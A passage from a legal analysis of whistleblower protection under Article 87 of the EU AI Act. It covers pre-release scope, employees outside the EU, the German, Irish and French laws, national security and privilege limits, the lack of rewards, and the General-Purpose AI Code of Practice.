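The doubt comes mainly from Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, so a company that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on the market. Putting into service includes a company's own use, but the definition covers only use in the EU, and only AI systems, meaning applications such as a coding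 assistant, not the models inside them.

On a narrow reading, the duties for general-purpose models start when the company releases the model. The Act's definition of such a model supports this reading because it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Recital 97 also supports this reading in part, by exempting a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

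On a wider reading, the Act can apply before a model's release. Article 2(8) exempts activity *on* a model, which on this reading includes testing it but not using it to run the company's servers, because that is work done *with* the model. Article 55 also requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development, which would be odd if the Act never applied before release. Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, although it excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before their release.

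The narrow reading fits the articles better, and a recital cannot override them, but the wider reading fits the purpose of Article 55 better. The wider reading is more convincing for a model that the company already uses in its European business than for one that only a research team in California has worked with. No court seems to have ruled on this.

An employee may keep her protection even if this argument fails. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information fell within the Directive's scope, and a serious argument on an unsettled point of law should often be enough, especially if a lawyer explained it to her before she reported. If the company is about to release the model without the required evaluations, she can also report an infringement that is very likely to occur. She cannot rely on this if the company has decided never to release the model.

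Some of the Act's bans clearly apply to internal use. For instance, a company that used software to infer the emotions of its own staff in Europe would break the Act unless it had a medical or safety reason.

### Staff outside the EU

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is located. The Directive's protections do not extend abroad in the same way. An American provider can therefore have duties under the Act while most of the people who know whether it fulfils them work in California on Californian contracts.

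AIWI interprets the protection against retaliation as covering only people whose contracts come under EU law. Koivula and Koch apply much the same test, but also count people who work in the EU on a foreign contract. Both views come from advocacy groups and are not independent of each other, because Koch founded AIWI. Neither text cites a provision for the test, and Article 4 of the Whistleblower Directive, which defines who qualifies, does not mention the law of the contract. The test is also loosely worded, since an employment contract comes under national law, such as Ireland's, not EU law as such.

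The case for protecting people who work in the EU under contracts governed by foreign law is firmer. Under the Rome I Regulation, which determines which law applies to a contract, an employer cannot avoid the mandatory protections of the country where an employee habitually works by choosing foreign law. An engineer in Dublin whose contract names Californian law should therefore still be able to rely on Irish whistleblower protection, though she may lose it if she moves permanently to the San Francisco office.

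The reverse case, a person working abroad on an EU contract, is less certain. Koivula and Koch think the Directive covers such a person, but protection may depend on whether the national whistleblower law applies to work done in another country.

A Californian on a Californian contract would almost certainly have to rely on American law. AIWI suggests that she might qualify for protection under US securities law if her information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders, and advises her to ask a lawyer first. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects some employees of the largest developers when they report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to the AI Office in Brussels.

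### Germany, Ireland and France

The Directive works through national law, so Article 87 is most useful where a country's whistleblower law covers the AI Act. The laws in all three of these countries cover it, though the arrangements for receiving reports differ.

| Country | Does its whistleblower law cover the AI Act? | Who takes reports from outside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, by name, since 29 July 2026 | The external reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice |
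| Ireland | Yes, by name, since 31 July 2026 | The Protected Disclosures Commissioner, and possibly a regulator |
| France | Yes, because it covers breaches of EU law in general | Authorities listed in a decree, or the Défenseur des droits |

Germany finished its law implementing the AI Act four days before Article 87 took effect. The government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), went to the chamber of the federal states in February, six months after the EU's deadline for naming supervisors. The final law, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), adds breaches of the AI Act to the list of breaches covered by the German whistleblower statute. The new entry covers the whole Act, including the duties for general-purpose models that only the Commission can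 enforce.

The German law also makes the federal network regulator (Bundesnetzagentur) the main AI supervisor and the central office for complaints about AI. An employee could easily mistake that office for a whistleblower channel, but would be safer reporting to the Federal Office of Justice.

Section 62 of the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) applies Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act to infringements of the AI Act. Much like Article 87, it is a single sentence. It took effect on 31 July under the Department of Enterprise's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026).

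The section does not name anyone to receive reports. Irish workers can normally report to a "prescribed person", a regulator the government has chosen for a particular subject, but Koivula and Koch found in 2025 that there was none for AI. It is unclear whether there is one now. The government has since appointed more AI supervisors through the Department of Enterprise's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, but supervising AI companies does not automatically make an agency a prescribed person. If there is none, workers can report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner.

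France did not need to amend its whistleblower law. The law covers breaches of EU law without listing particular acts, as the Région Nouvelle-Aquitaine's *Procédure de recueil des signalements* (2023) explains to the region's staff. The weak point is the 2022 list of authorities that can receive external reports. The list, which appears in *La protection des lanceurs d'alerte en France* (2026), a report by the French ombudsman (Défenseur des droits), includes the data protection authority (CNIL), the consumer protection directorate and the cybersecurity agency, but not the media regulator, Arcom.

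This omission matters because Arcom was to become one of France's main AI supervisors. An undated article, *EU AI Act Implementation*, describes a plan for seventeen supervisors, with Arcom responsible for seven types of AI use. France had not formally appointed them when the article appeared, and it is unclear how far the appointments have progressed since. CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) mentions only CNIL's own appointment, in 2025, as an authority protecting fundamental rights. CNIL expected further powers in 2026.

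A French employee whose report belongs with Arcom can send it to the ombudsman, which directs it to a suitable authority. She can also go to a competent EU body, according to the reporting procedure of the ESRF, a research centre in Grenoble. The ombudsman may be slow, since it received 929 requests from whistleblowers in 2025, up from 519 the year before. It has asked the government to complete the list of authorities and to state explicitly that a listed authority may forward a report directly to any other authority that can deal with it.

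### If a national law omits the AI Act

An employee is in a more difficult position if her country's whistleblower law has a closed list of EU laws that has not been updated to include the AI Act. The Directive's annex does not help her, because it does not list the Act either. She could argue that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and that national courts must interpret national law, as far as its wording allows, in line with EU law.

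That may work if the list is ambiguous, but a court cannot rewrite a list that is clearly complete. She also cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, because under settled EU case law a directive cannot by itself impose duties on private parties. An employee of a public body could invoke the Directive's precise provisions against the state. The employee of an AI company might have to sue her government for failing to transpose the Directive properly, which could get her damages but not reinstatement.

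According to Koivula and Koch, the European Commission reported in 2024 that several countries needed to improve their whistleblower laws, including which breaches the laws covered and how they protected people from retaliation. A court in one of these countries might therefore decide that a report of an AI Act infringement is outside the law's scope, or accept that it is covered but still give the person who made it too little protection.

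The Directive required the Commission to publish a fuller evaluation by 17 December 2025 and to consider whether the Directive should cover more EU laws. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, lists the evaluation on its page of links, *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, but the Commission does not appear to have published its conclusions. Adding the AI Act to the annex would be an easy improvement to recommend.

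### National security and legal privilege

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An engineer who finds that a targeting system built only for an army is inaccurate therefore has no infringement of the Act to report. If her employer also sells the general-purpose model behind that system to the public, the Act still applies to the public version.

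Even then, Article 87 does not allow her to hand over classified documents, because the Directive does not change the rules on classified information. The Directive also excludes reports about defence and security procurement unless EU procurement law covers the contract. Koivula and Koch note that EU courts interpret the underlying security exception strictly, so an employer cannot avoid the Directive merely by calling a project sensitive. But someone whose only evidence is classified needs a separate, secure reporting route, which the French ombudsman has asked the government to create.

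Legal privilege can also limit what employees of ordinary companies can disclose. If a provider's outside lawyers write a memo concluding that its model breaches Article 55, the memo would be excellent evidence, but the Directive does not override the confidentiality of lawyer-client communications. The underlying facts, such as missing evaluations, do not become privileged when the company sends them to a lawyer, so an engineer who has seen the memo would do better to report those facts and take legal advice before sending the memo itself.

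### No rewards

The Directive does not provide for rewards, and AIWI notes that the AI Office offers none. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects. Koivula and Koch credit its programme with more than $6.3 billion in sanctions since 2010, though some of the whistleblowers might have come forward without the money.

An employee of an AI company may lose valuable shares as well as her salary if she is forced out. The Directive entitles her to full compensation for retaliation, which should in principle include the shares, but she may wait years for a judgment. Governments can offer financial help during legal proceedings, but they do not have to. Belgium helps whistleblowers with legal costs. In France, the ombudsman is still calling for a support fund, and it has asked the government to examine whether whistleblowers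 who resign because of retaliation could get unemployment benefit.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 partly fills some of these gaps, but only through voluntary commitments. Signatories to its safety and security chapter, which is for providers of models with systemic risk, agree to promote a healthy risk culture. Examples include informing staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks.

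That wording is broader than Article 87 because it covers risks as well as infringements and does not depend on where a person works. An engineer in California who reported a serious danger that broke no rule could fall within it. The Code is less helpful on models that never leave the company, because it is meant to help providers comply with the Act and cannot widen the Act's scope.

The promise is also hard to enforce. The Code lists non-retaliation as one of several examples of a healthy risk culture, so a signatory could point to other evidence, such as staff surveys. An employee fired in retaliation could not sue under the Code itself, though she might have a claim if her contract included the same promise. The AI Office could consider the retaliation when judging whether the company follows the Code, but it has no power to reinstate her.
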